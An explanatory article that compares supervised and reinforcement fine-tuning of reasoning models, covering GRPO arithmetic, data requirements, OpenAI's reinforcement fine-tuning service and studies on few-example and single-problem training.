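# Reinforcement fine-tuning and supervised fine-tuning of reasoning models: data needs, overfitting and generalisation from few examples

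## How do supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning work?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) both adapt an existing language model to a new task by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Both need much less training than it took to create the original model. They differ in where the training text comes from. In SFT, a person or another model writes the responses, and training makes the model reproduce them token by token. In RFT, the model writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Research papers often call the second method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because the score usually comes from a check that a computer can run.

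### Chains of thought and reasoning models

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one of them and adds it to the input for the next position. When given a sum, a model can write the answer immediately or write out intermediate steps first. Those steps become part of the input, so the final answer depends on them. This kind of reasoning text is called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

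*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the difference between instruction-tuned and reasoning models with a request for a short poem about a goldfish. DeepSeek V3, an instruction-tuned model, wrote the poem immediately. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, wrote several paragraphs about bowls, fins, sunlight and rhyme before writing the poem. On harder problems, this reasoning can run to thousands of tokens.

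The starting model, meaning the model before the fine-tuning under study, can be a base model, an instruction-tuned model or a reasoning model. A base model has only learned to continue text from a huge collection, so it may well follow a question with more questions. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests and responses. A reasoning model has usually had both kinds of training, plus training on long chains of thought. Results for one type of model can't be assumed to hold for another. For example, a base model can improve a good deal just by learning to state its answer in the form a test expects and then stop, while a reasoning model has little left to gain this way. Many published comparisons of SFT and RFT nevertheless start from base or instruction-tuned models.

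Training a model on reasoning that has passed some check is older than reasoning models. In Lambert's account, the self-taught reasoner (STaR) and related projects of 2022 and 2023 used known answers to encourage good chains of thought. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO, now the standard algorithm for RFT. That same year, the openly documented model Tülu 3 was trained from an instruction-tuned model using rewards for correct answers, and OpenAI's o1 brought reasoning models to the public. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) then described a recipe in detail, and Lambert lists more than two dozen technical reports on reasoning models from 2025.

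### Supervised fine-tuning: copying worked solutions

Take a small problem: pens come in packs of three, a pack costs 2 euros, what do twelve pens cost? A worked solution might read: "Twelve pens are four packs. Four times 2 is 8. Answer: 8." The training set for SFT consists of many such pairs, a problem *x* and a worked solution *y* made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T. The loss is the quantity that training drives down, and Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, write it as the average over all pairs of

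$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where *p*_θ is the probability under the model with weights θ.

To compute the SFT loss, the software goes through the solution from left to right. At each position it feeds in the problem and the preceding part of the solution, reads off the probability that the model assigned to the solution's next token, and adds the negative logarithm of that probability to the total. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. A training step then raises the probability of the given token at each position at the expense of other tokens. The push is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so tokens that the model would have written anyway hardly change the weights, and unlikely ones change them a lot. Pretraining uses the same loss, as Lambert explains. The main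 difference is that SFT masks the problem's tokens, so the model learns to write solutions and not questions.

This loss doesn't measure whether the answer is right, and it gives the word "are" as much weight as the multiplication. Suppose the model would have started with "One pen costs two thirds of a euro", which also leads to 8. SFT still lowers the probability of that opening, because the given solution starts differently. If the given solution contains a mistake, SFT trains the model to reproduce it.

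SFT also creates a mismatch between training and use, because the model continues from part of somebody else's solution during training but from its own text afterwards. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT to behaviour cloning, an older technique in which a learner copies an expert's actions. In behaviour cloning, a small departure from those actions leads to situations that no demonstration covered, and the errors compound. The advantage of SFT is its dense signal, since a 500-token solution supplies 500 targets. The model also does not have to generate any text during training.

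### Reinforcement fine-tuning: grading the model's own attempts

RFT needs no solution to copy. Its aim is to maximise the expected score of the model's own responses,

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\,y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

averaged over the training problems, where *r* is the grader's score and the response *y* comes from the model under training. A run repeats one cycle many times.

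The cycle starts with a batch of problems. For each problem, the model writes several complete attempts, or rollouts, which differ because the software draws tokens at random. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), an engineer's account of such runs on one or a few graphics processors, reports that writing rollouts takes most of the running time because it is the only stage that has to produce text token by token.

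The grader then scores each rollout. For a maths problem, it is usually a short program that extracts the final answer, compares it with a reference and returns 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. It does not assess the chain of thought. The accuracy reward in *DeepSeek-R1* works this way.

A score on its own does not tell the algorithm which way to push. On an easy problem almost every attempt earns a 1, and on a hard one a 1 is remarkable. What matters is how a rollout did compared with what one could expect on that problem, and this difference is the advantage. An earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected score. Verma points out that this network is usually about as large as the model itself and roughly doubles the memory a run needs. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without it and compares each rollout with the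 others for the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where *G* is the number of rollouts in the group.

Suppose the model makes 8 rollouts on a problem and gets 2 of them right. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. Each right rollout is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Each right rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Apart from rounding, the eight advantages add up to zero.

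For right-or-wrong rewards there is a shortcut. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with *k* right answers the standard deviation is √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*, which for 2 out of 8 gives √12 / 8 = 0.433 again. Other splits follow in the same way:

| Right answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
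|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a strong push upward and a rare failure a strong push downward.

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. In the example, the update raises the probability of each token in the two correct rollouts with weight 1.73 and lowers the probability of each token in the six wrong ones with weight 0.58. This is crude, because a correct rollout may contain a useless detour and a wrong one may be sound until its last line. GRPO relies on averaging over many rollouts, so that steps that appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones gain probability.

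GRPO uses a limit from PPO to keep one batch from changing the model too much. For each token, the software divides the new probability by the one it recorded when the model wrote the token. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band, typically about 20% either way in Verma's account, the token stops contributing to further change in that direction. For example, if a token in a correct rollout had probability 0.10, it stops contributing to increases on that batch once its probability reaches 0.12. Many set-ups also subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, to keep the model near its starting point.

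The updated model then generates the next batch of rollouts. Training on samples from the model's current output distribution is called on-policy training, and GRPO relies on it. The probability ratio can correct for rollouts from a slightly older version of the model, but it does not work reliably for rollouts from a much older one.

### Groups without a signal

When all 8 rollouts are wrong, every reward is 0, and when all 8 are right, every reward is 1. In both cases each reward equals the mean, so the numerator of each advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to make the advantages zero instead of undefined. A problem that is too easy or too hard therefore contributes nothing to the GRPO update.

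How often this happens depends on the chance *p* that a single rollout is right. A group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability *p*^G + (1 − *p*)^G. With 8 rollouts, that is 10% for *p* = 0.25 and 66% for *p* = 0.05. In the latter case, it is still about 4% with 64 rollouts. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems for which others had recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B, a model without reasoning training, found the answer in 64 attempts. They calculated that 44% of the problems would give no signal with 8 rollouts per problem, and 17% with 64. In the recorded attempts, the model had solved 11.2% of the problems either never or every time. These figures describe one fixed model, not a training run. With a stronger model, presumably far fewer problems would give no signal because they were too hard, and more because they were too easy. Still, the number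 of training problems can be much larger than the number an RFT run learns from.

To avoid unanimous groups, many teams screen the problems beforehand and keep those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, Lambert reports. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups during training and samples others in their place. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. Without that division, the advantages in the worked example would be +0.75 and −0.25. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 artificial problems, GRPO raised the average solve rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99 within 150 steps, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88. Each simulated "model" had a single adjustable number per problem, so the result is little evidence of how large the effect is in a language model,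 but it is a reason to check which variant each paper used before comparing RFT results across papers.

### How the two methods relate

SFT and RFT have similar gradients, which are the directions in which they move the weights. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, SFT averages ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the given solutions, while RFT averages *r*(*x*, *y*) ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the model's own rollouts. One can also treat SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning in which the reward is 1 / *p*(*y* | *x*) for an exact reproduction of the given solution and zero for every other response. The less likely the solution was under the model, the larger this implied reward, so SFT pushes the model most strongly towards text that is least like its own.

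The same set of problems also produces more training text under RFT than under SFT. According to Lambert, SFT usually goes over its data once or twice, while RLVR can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. With SFT, 100 problems supply 100 fixed texts. With RFT, the same 100 problems at 8 rollouts each and 50 passes produce 40,000 attempts, most of them different. However, each attempt is only marked right or wrong, while a worked solution shows every step. Experiments are needed to determine which method works better with few examples.

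### Rejection sampling, the other "RFT"

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a third method, between the other two. It has a model write many solutions, keeps the ones with right answers, and runs ordinary SFT on those. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-7B on the GSM8K training set, about 7,500 grade-school word problems with human-written solutions. It then solved 35.9% of the test problems. They had this fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to every training problem, threw out those with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic, and kept one for each distinct list of equations. About 53 solutions per problem were correct, but only about 5 were distinct. Fine-tuning the base model afresh on these and the original data raised the score to 41.7%. Pooling solutions from several LLaMA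 models raised it to 49.3%.

A larger model, LLaMA-33B, did not improve after training on its own samples (54.6% before, 54.5% after). About 89% of its attempts at the training problems were correct, but it found fewer than 3 distinct solutions to each. Adding correct solutions apparently helps little if they repeat those already in the training set.

When 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, rejection sampling trains the model on those two with equal weight and discards the other six, whereas GRPO also lowers the probability of the six. Rejection sampling in this form draws all its samples from one frozen model, whereas in RFT the model that generates the rollouts changes with every update. When all 8 rollouts are correct, GRPO gets no training signal from the problem, while rejection sampling gets eight more solutions to train on.

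Yuan and colleagues abbreviated rejection-sampling fine-tuning to RFT, and Jiang and colleagues write "Rejection Fine-Tuning (RFT)". *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) uses the same name for SFT on responses from a teacher model such as GPT-4, filtered for right answers, rather than on the model's own samples. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a training service that the company is now winding down, uses RFT for the reinforcement method. A results table that ranks "RFT" above SFT may therefore be comparing two kinds of SFT. It is safest to spell out rejection-sampling fine-tuning, keep RFT for the reinforcement method, and check how the wrong attempts were used in each paper.

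### What people have to supply

All of these methods need problems. Beyond that they need quite different things from the people who prepare the data, as the pen problem shows:

| Kind of label | What it would be for the pen problem | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | "Twelve pens are four packs. Four times 2 is 8. Answer: 8." | SFT |
| Step label | A mark that "four packs" is correct, or that one step written out | Scoring single steps during RFT, or demonstrating part of a solution |
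| Answer-only label | 8 | RFT, and the filter in rejection sampling |
| Grader | A program that finds the final number and compares it with 8 | RFT |

In the pen example, a worked solution takes little more effort to write than the answer alone. For a diagnosis or a legal question, a specialist has to write out a whole line of thought, while the conclusion may already be on file. Step labels also take a lot of work, since somebody has to read each solution line by line, but they can be worth the effort. According to Yuan and colleagues, Lightman and colleagues (2023) used a large set of human step judgements to show that a reward model trained on steps helps more than one trained on final outcomes.

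A grader often uses answer-only labels, but it doesn't have to. It can run code against a set of tests, which somebody must write. When the answer is a paragraph of prose, the grader is usually another language model that applies written criteria, and the experts' work is to write those criteria.

The choice between SFT and RFT does not determine how much human expertise goes into training. Many worked solutions used for SFT come from a stronger model, a practice called distillation, in which case no person writes the reasoning. A reasoning model that learns a new task through RFT from answer-only labels may have learned to reason from many worked solutions earlier. A fair count of the expert-written reasoning behind a result must therefore include any used to train the starting model.

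### Three senses of generalisation

A model can score well on its training problems by memorising them, so researchers test it on something else. Their choices of test differ enough that two papers reporting on "generalisation" can measure different things.

Generalisation in the narrowest sense is success on new problems of the same kind, such as other word problems about prices after training on word problems about prices. Transfer is success on other tasks, such as physics or planning after training on maths. Tests of transfer are out-of-distribution tests, which use rules, domains or inputs that differ from those in training. Retention means keeping abilities that the starting model already had, and losing them is called forgetting. The same test can measure transfer or retention. A rise in score shows transfer if the starting model could not do the task, and a fall shows forgetting if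 it could.

In one run by Hou and colleagues, tests showed improvement on the trained subject, transfer to other reasoning tasks, and forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with SFT on 15,607 maths problems, each with one correct solution by the larger model Qwen3-14B. The model's score rose from 63.6 to 75.0 on MATH500, a test of competition maths, and from 10.9 to 42.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. On MMLU-Pro, which has exam questions from many subjects, its score fell from 9.2 to 1.1.

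The last conclusion is uncertain, however. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so random guessing would score about 10. A model that scores 1.1 is probably giving many answers in a form that the scoring program cannot read, and the base model's 9.2 doesn't show that it knew the material either. The jump on BIG-Bench Hard may partly have the same cause, since a base model that never states its answer properly can gain a lot by learning to do so. Convincing evidence of forgetting would require a starting model that scored well above chance.

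## Can a reasoning model learn an expert task from a few dozen answers?

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), a service for customising its o1 reasoning models. A presenter said in the livestream that with "as little as a few dozen examples" a model would learn to reason in new and effective ways about a customer's field. A colleague added that regular fine-tuning could not do that. The demonstration that followed used about 1,100 examples.

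### The gene demonstration

The task was to name the gene behind a patient's rare disease. A computational biologist at Berkeley Lab and his partners, including the Charité hospital in Germany, had gone through hundreds of published case reports and recorded which symptoms each patient had, which were absent, and which mutated gene caused the disease. The model received the case report with both lists of symptoms and had to list candidate genes, starting with the most likely, and explain its answer. The only label was the name of the gene, so no doctor had to write out a diagnosis step by step.

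The grader gave 1 point if the right gene came first and about 0.7 if it came second, and the score fell towards zero further down the list. Partial credit lets a model learn from hard cases where it never ranks the right gene first. If a model puts the right gene second in three rollouts and sixth in the other five, a grader that only rewarded first place would give all eight a 0, and the case would contribute nothing to training under GRPO. With credit by rank, the three better lists score above the group's mean and become more likely. OpenAI describes its algorithm as a policy-gradient method that samples several responses per problem, so partial credit probably helped in much the same way.

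The correct genes in the validation cases never appeared as answers in the training cases. Memorising which symptoms went with which gene therefore would not have helped, and the model must have learned about the validation genes in its earlier training. It presumably learned from the 1,100 answers how to use that knowledge, for example by ruling out genes whose typical symptoms were absent.

On about 200 cases, o1-mini put the right gene first 17% of the time before fine-tuning and 31% afterwards. The larger o1 did so 25% of the time without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model listed the right gene somewhere in its answer in up to 45% of cases, according to the news site The Decoder. With 200 cases, each of these percentages has a standard error of about 3 points. The rise from 17% to 31% is 28 more cases, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead over o1 is only 12 cases and could well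 disappear with another sample of patients.

The demonstration can't show that RFT needs fewer examples than SFT, because it didn't include an SFT run. Training o1-mini by SFT on the same 1,100 gene names might have produced some of the gain too. The demonstration also didn't include a run with only a few dozen cases. The biologist said he had no like-for-like comparison with existing bioinformatics tools, which normally also use the patient's genome data.

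### When OpenAI recommends the method

OpenAI's guide to the service lists several conditions for customers to check before they start. Qualified experts working independently, with the same information as the model, should reach the same answer. The starting model must already succeed some of the time, because RFT cannot raise a success rate of 0%. Its scores must also fall between the lowest and highest possible. The task should be hard to guess correctly, because the grader would reward the bad reasoning behind a lucky guess.

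The conditions on success and scores exist because the algorithm learns from differences between attempts. These conditions also narrow the original claim considerably. The gene task met them because o1-mini already answered about one case in six correctly. Training would probably fail from the start on a task that depends on facts absent from the model's earlier training, however good the few dozen answers were.

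Expert agreement is hard to get in some professions. If two competent lawyers would decide a case differently, a grader with one reference answer will mark down reasoning that the other lawyer would accept. In its summary of the December announcements, OpenAI recommended RFT mainly for tasks with a "correct" answer that is easy to grade. Its customers' three main uses fit that description. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* lists them as turning instructions into working code, extracting facts into a fixed format, and applying complicated rules.

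OpenAI's guide recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples to find out whether RFT helps at all. Dozens can be meaningful if their quality is high, and more is better after that, up to a limit of 50,000. Microsoft sold RFT of the same OpenAI model, o4-mini, through its Azure cloud, and its *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)* suggests a few hundred examples at first and about 1,000 if necessary. Microsoft (2026) later recommended beginning with 10 to 100 to check the grader and the set-up before moving on. According to these guides, a few dozen examples are enough for a pilot. Even a small data set can be expensive to train on, because the cost depends on how many attempts the model writes. Microsoft automatically paused jobs once training and grading had cost 5,000 dollars.

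### OpenRFT: a hundred answers per task

In *OpenRFT*, released in December 2024, Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried to build something like OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service from openly available models. It is one of the few experiments that start from a reasoning model and use very little data. They trained Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B on eight kinds of multiple-choice science question, such as predicting the fitness of mutated proteins or the stability of perovskites, a class of crystals. Each task had 100 training questions, labelled only with the correct answer, and another 100 for testing, except for one task with 49 test questions.

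The labels contained no reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues had the model produce its own by attempting each training question up to 64 times. They kept the first attempt that reached the right answer as a worked solution, or used the bare answer if all 64 attempts failed. They ran SFT on these solutions and then reinforcement learning with PPO. The final answer counted for 70% of the reward, and the other 30% came from a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. They expanded the 100 questions to 600 by having GPT-4o-mini reword each one five times and shuffling the answer options.

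| Training | Mean accuracy over the eight tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.403 |
| RFT on final answers | 0.402 |
| RFT on final answers and step scores | 0.405 |
| SFT on the model's own solutions | 0.415 |
| SFT on its own solutions, then RFT with step scores | 0.437 |
| The same, with reworded questions | 0.447 |
| The same, with three similar solved questions in the prompt | 0.443 |
| SFT on solutions by a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview | 0.31 |

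RFT alone on 100 answers did not help. The best recipe gained 4.4 percentage points, or 11% relative to the starting score, which is the figure Zhang and colleagues report. Almost half of that gain came from the perovskite task, where accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.59. With 749 test questions, the averages have a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the small gain from SFT alone could be noise. The best recipe's gain is more likely to be real, though its size is uncertain. Two general models, GPT-4o-mini (0.583) and o1-mini (0.639), scored far higher with no training on the tasks.

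SFT on solutions by the stronger model gave the worst result. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the ways the two models reason, but the token limit may be a simpler explanation. They cut training texts off at 2,048 tokens and counted a test answer as wrong if it had not appeared within 2,048 tokens. A model that had learned to write like a more long-winded teacher could easily reach that limit before answering. In either case this is a weak SFT baseline, and the experiment did not include solutions written by people. Zhang and colleagues expect that a few dozen examples with expert reasoning would improve the results, but they did not try it.

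OpenRFT is a single early attempt that trained only a small set of weights added to an 8-billion-parameter model. A stronger starting model would give RFT more correct attempts to reinforce, and Zhang and colleagues expected better results from one. Still, their experiment is much closer to "a few dozen examples" than OpenAI's demonstration, and answers alone were not enough. Later work on training with a single mathematics problem had more success, but it used models that already had a lot of mathematical knowledge.

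### SFT and RFT on the same medical data

Most studies that compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same expert data use thousands of items, so they are better evidence of which method to choose than of how little data it needs. One of the smaller medical data sets was used to train MedVLM-R1, a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about medical images. It gained 20% in accuracy from 600 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025). The same paper reviews such work and concludes that models trained with reinforcement learning consistently outperform those trained with SFT.

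That conclusion is too strong, although some results support it. *GMAI-VL-R1* (2025) compares SFT and reinforcement learning on medical images, starting from the same base model. The SFT model answered 47.42% of disease-diagnosis questions correctly, and the reinforcement learning model answered 50.64%. The two models' scores were closer on simpler recognition tasks.

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), by contrast, applied the two methods separately to what it calls its base model and found that SFT gave the most accurate final answers to medical questions. SFT did so even though it made the reasoning worse by the study's own measure, while reinforcement learning improved both the reasoning and the medical facts in it. A likely reason is that worked solutions contain facts. A right-or-wrong score can make a model use a fact it already knows more often, but it can't supply a fact that never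 appears in the model's attempts.

*Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) has a cleaner design. The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after SFT on m23k, a medical training set, and trained it on the same 7,627 hard questions in three ways: SFT, GRPO, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The combination consistently did best. SFT alone mainly helped on questions that require reasoning, while GRPO alone helped on both those and questions that require knowledge. This is nearly the reverse of *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, where SFT favoured knowledge. The starting models may explain the difference, since a model that has just had medical SFT has less to gain from more of it.

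*Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports runs that split 46,758 hospital cases between SFT and GRPO in different proportions. The model had to assign each hospital stay to a diagnosis-related group, the code that determines the payment. At every split, GRPO raised Pass@1, the share of cases the model got right in one attempt, and lowered Pass@8, the share it got right at least once in eight. How good the final model could get depended largely on the SFT stage, where each doubling of the number of examples improved performance by about the same amount. Using more SFT and less GRPO also shortened training. A few dozen answers would probably achieve little on a task like this, where the model has to learn a large set of specialised codes.

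SFT on bare answers can also hurt a model's explanations. *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026) describes models trained on radiology reports, first with SFT on disease labels and then with GRPO. On reports from the MIMIC collection, a Llama model's reasoning recall, a score for its explanations, was 0.171 at the start, 0.000 after SFT and 0.647 after GRPO. Apparently SFT had taught it to give the label and stop. This didn't happen with a Phi3 model, whose score rose from 0.400 to 0.715 after SFT and was 0.714 after GRPO. GRPO always followed SFT in this experiment, so the results don't show what it would have done alone.

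### Legal reasoning and legal translation

In law, rewarding only the final answer may give a model too little to learn from. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compares two rewards for reinforcement learning on Gemma-3-4B. One depended only on whether the model predicted the court's final order. The other scored its reasoning against a rubric of the legal issues in the case. Another language model graded the outputs in both cases. The starting model scored 4.02 on the test. Training on final orders raised the score to 4.31, and training on the rubric raised it to 4.77, about level with the much larger Gemma-3-27B at 4.82.

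A model trained on a rubric has an advantage when the test rewards the same qualities, but this one also predicted the final order more accurately than the model rewarded for the final order itself. Perhaps wrong arguments led to the right order too often for that reward to teach the model much. Training with the rubric reward took 41.6 hours, compared with 18.6 for the final-order reward, and somebody also has to produce the rubrics.

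Legal translation differs from other expert tasks in that a sentence can have many good translations. An, Jungo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Before Translation*, trained three small models on Swiss laws. They had DeepSeek-R1 reason about and translate 40,000 sentences, then kept the half where its translation came closest to the official one. They used 90% of the resulting 19,979 sentence pairs for training. One SFT variant trained on the official translations alone, and the other on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed by the official translation. RFT used GRPO with four rollouts per sentence. Its reward combined a check for the right format with ChrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with the official one.

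The table gives scores on COMET, a neural measure of translation quality on which higher is better:

| Starting model | Before training | SFT on translations | SFT on reasoning and translations | RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.05 | 76.47 | 69.88 | 79.47 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 77.99 | 77.25 | 76.88 | 81.52 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.49 | 82.45 | 79.02 | 83.08 |

RFT gave the best results with all three models, although it went through the data only once while SFT had up to ten passes. It improved Gemma, the strongest of the three, the least. OpenAI's o3 scored 85.92 without training on the task. SFT made the models slightly worse on three of the four measures, and SFT with reasoning made all three models worse on all four.

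An and colleagues suspect that the models could already reason and that formulaic reasoning steps added little. The way they built the data may also have hurt performance. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning led to its own translation, but they replaced that translation with the official one. The model was therefore trained to reproduce the reasoning for one wording and then write another.

It is hard to tell how much better the RFT translations are. A legal expert rated 240 translations from 1 to 10, and ChrF had a correlation of only 0.05 with these ratings, which is indistinguishable from zero. The reward was therefore almost useless as a guide to what the expert valued. COMET, which was not part of the reward, had a correlation of 0.24. The rise in COMET scores is some evidence that the translations improved, but it doesn't show whether a lawyer would prefer the RFT version.

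### What became of OpenAI's service

OpenAI released RFT for o4-mini in May 2025. Any organisation that had verified its identity could use it, Chris McKay reported on the website Maginative. A year later the company began to close its whole fine-tuning platform, including SFT. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI says the remaining customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

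RFT probably ended sooner, because o4-mini was the only model that supported it. OpenAI had scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. By November, o4-mini was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, as one would expect if the shutdown went ahead. In that case, even the first customers could use their fine-tuned models for less than a year and a half. OpenAI had already retired o1-mini in October 2025, so outside researchers can no longer repeat the gene demonstration with the original model through OpenAI.

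OpenAI explained the shutdown in an email to developers, quoted in Sawers (2026), *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that fewer uses required fine-tuning. These reasons apply best to SFT, which customers often used to fix a format or a tone. They don't show that RFT failed at expert tasks. Some customers may have found that a newer model did their task well enough without it, much as the untrained o1-mini outscored every model in the OpenRFT experiment. In the same article, Laurie Voss of the software company Arize said that a few companies with their own machine-learning teams, such as Cursor and Cognition, were doing more reinforcement learning than ever, while most others had moved their effort to prompts, tools and tests.

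Other companies still sell RFT, mostly for open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service that offers both SFT and reinforcement learning. The service started with 14 models from the Qwen and Llama families and has since added more than 20, including versions of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek. Customers supply the data and the rewards, and the company runs the hardware. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises a similar service in which customers own the resulting models. Microsoft was still extending RFT for o4-mini to more Azure regions in April 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI announced it was winding down its own platform.

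## How can reinforcement learning improve a model with a single problem?

RFT with 100 answers per task did not improve the reasoning model in the OpenRFT experiment. A few months later, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, doubled a model's average score on six maths tests by training it on one problem with one answer. The two results don't contradict each other, because Wang and Yang's team started with a base model that had already been trained on a lot of mathematics. But one problem contains almost no new information, and researchers still disagree about what the model learned from it.

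### A problem about wind on a sail

In the best-known of the training problems, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind's speed. The pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds at 8 miles per hour, and the model has to find the speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds.

The formula is *P* = *kAV*³. The first case gives 4 = *k* × 2 × 512, so *k* = 1/256. The second gives 32 = 4*V*³/256, so *V*³ = 2,048 and *V* is about 12.7. The data set's label is 12.8, which is slightly wrong. The label contains only the final answer, and the model never received a worked solution.

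The starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, could already do most of the training problem. In 128 attempts, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70, and only 6.3% were 12.8, the labelled answer. It usually got every step right up to the cube root. If 6.3% of rollouts match the label, about 40% of groups of 8 contain at least one match, which is enough for the model to start learning with GRPO.

The training software needs a full batch, so Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem. The model attempted each copy 8 times, making 1,024 attempts per step. Over 2,000 steps, it made about two million attempts at the same problem, so the method reduces the number of labels needed but not the computing time.

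| Training problems | MATH500 (%) | Average of six maths tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| The wind problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| A problem about a circle | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Both | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 problems, including both | 73.6 | 35.9 |

The headline figure of 73.6% thus comes from training on the circle problem, which asks for the slope of a line that cuts a given circle in a chord of length 4. The starting model solved this problem in 21.9% of attempts. With 500 test questions, scores near 73% have a standard error of about 2 points, so MATH500 doesn't reliably distinguish the four trained models. All four scores are probably a little too high, because Wang and colleagues saved each model every 20 steps and reported the checkpoint that did best on the tests themselves.

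They found the wind problem by training on all 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much the model's success rate on each varied during that run, so choosing a single problem took 1,209 labels. However, the choice didn't matter much. They tried 14 problems one at a time, including some from the bottom of the ranking, and 12 of them raised the best MATH500 score to between 64% and 75%. The other two gave 54.0% and 45.0%. One had a wrong label and the other was too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward on either.

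The subject of the problem also mattered little. The model answered 66.1% of the number theory questions in MATH500 correctly after training on one number theory problem, and 82.3% after training on a precalculus problem. Its improvement therefore did not come from knowledge of the training problem's subject.

### Improvement after the problem is solved

By step 100, the model was getting the training problem right almost every time, but its test scores kept rising. With the wind problem, its average across the six tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the circle problem, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalisation.

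The model could keep learning from a single problem because its accuracy on that problem stayed slightly below 100%. A group of 8 correct rollouts gives GRPO no signal, so learning depended on occasional wrong answers. These came from the extra randomness created by an entropy bonus in the training loss, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. At 99.5% accuracy, for example, about 4% of groups contain an error, or about five of the 128 copies of the problem in each step. Such rare failures have a strong effect under GRPO.

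Without the entropy bonus, test scores barely improved after step 150. The bonus added 2.3 points to the average, and sampling the rollouts more randomly added another 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bonus makes the model try new ways of writing, while the reward on the one problem penalises those that spoil a calculation it can already do. They present this as a hypothesis and leave a rigorous analysis to others.

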